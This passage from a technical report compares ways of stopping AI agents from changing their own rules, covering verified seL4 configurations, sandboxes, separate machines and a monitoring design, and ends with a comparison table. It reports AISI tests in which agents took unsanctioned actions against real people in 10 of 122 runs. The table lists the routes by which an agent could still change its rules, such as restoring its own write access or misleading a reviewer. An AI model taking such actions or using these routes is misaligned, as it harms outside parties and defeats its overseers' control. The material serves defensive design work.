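The initial configuration also has to be right. The seL4 white paper promises security for "a correctly configured seL4-based system". If the start-up configuration accidentally gives the agent a capability to write the rules, the kernel will let it write them. In *Secure architectures on a verified microkernel*, Boyton therefore developed a program that sets up a system from a formal description, with a proof that it does so correctly. An administrator still has to check that the description matches what they want.

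The proofs apply only to particular configurations. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the verification work, completed the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm processors in 2025 and the confidentiality proof in August 2026. In June it proved the correctness of a version for real-time systems on RISC-V processors. For the 64-bit x86 processors in most PCs and servers, seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists a proof that the kernel meets its specification but no proof of integrity. No verified configuration covers start-up or the hardware that restricts devices' access to memory.

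The assumptions behind a proof are sometimes wrong. The seL4 (2026) release notes for version 16.0.0, published in July, describe two flaws that affected verified configurations. One, in cache management, let a program with enough capabilities crash the system. The other could let one program overwrite a processor register that belonged to another. The proofs were still valid, but some of their assumptions about low-level code were false. Version 17.0.0 followed an audit of code outside the proofs, and the seL4 project thanked Anthropic for reporting some of the problems.

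Verification is also becoming easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that it used to take years of expert work, and reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Even an organization that wouldn't replace its operating system might therefore now be able to verify a small matcher or installer.

### The limit that all the designs share

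All these designs limit what an agent can access, but they don't ensure that it uses that access well. An agent with permission to edit a program can still add a bug to it. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. They used internet access that the institute had deliberately allowed, and they did not escape their sandbox.

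The table compares the designs, including the capability systems. In every design, the agent can still influence the rules through a reviewer who has permission to change them and relies on what the agent reports, so the fourth column lists only other routes.

| Design | What stays true whatever the agent does | What has to work correctly | Other routes that remain | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
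| File permission, agent's own account | nothing | every program under the account, including the agent | the agent can restore its own write access | almost none |
| Harness rules | no refused tool call reaches its tool | the harness and everything that protects it from changes | scripts, misdirected helper programs | low |
| Biba's rule | nothing at a lower level affects the rules | the labels, the kernel and any program with an exception | mistakes by programs with an exception | the agent loses rights when it reads untrusted text |
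| Operating-system sandbox | the agent's commands write only to permitted folders | the kernel, the sandbox program and its settings | approved exceptions, outside programs that use workspace files | low, but some tasks need more access |
| Separate account | the agent can't write the rules or change their access settings | the kernel and all programs that run as root | misdirected trusted programs | some setup |
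| Separate machine | control of the agent's machine gives no write access to the rules | the gateway, the network limits and the handling of passwords | requests that the gateway handles wrongly | a second machine and its upkeep |
| Kairos | nothing leaves the virtual machine before the monitor releases it | the host, the virtual machine software, the monitor and the model's provider | harmful effects that the policy or reviewer releases | short delays and more model use |
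| Object capabilities | the agent gets no reference unless it creates the object or a program that holds the reference passes it on | the language or kernel, and programs connected to both sides | shared writable objects, misdirected programs | rewriting existing software |
| Verified kernel | the agent's kernel calls change only what the policy allows | the hardware, start-up code, initial configuration and trusted components | permitted messages that a component handles wrongly | few fully verified platforms, and specialist work |
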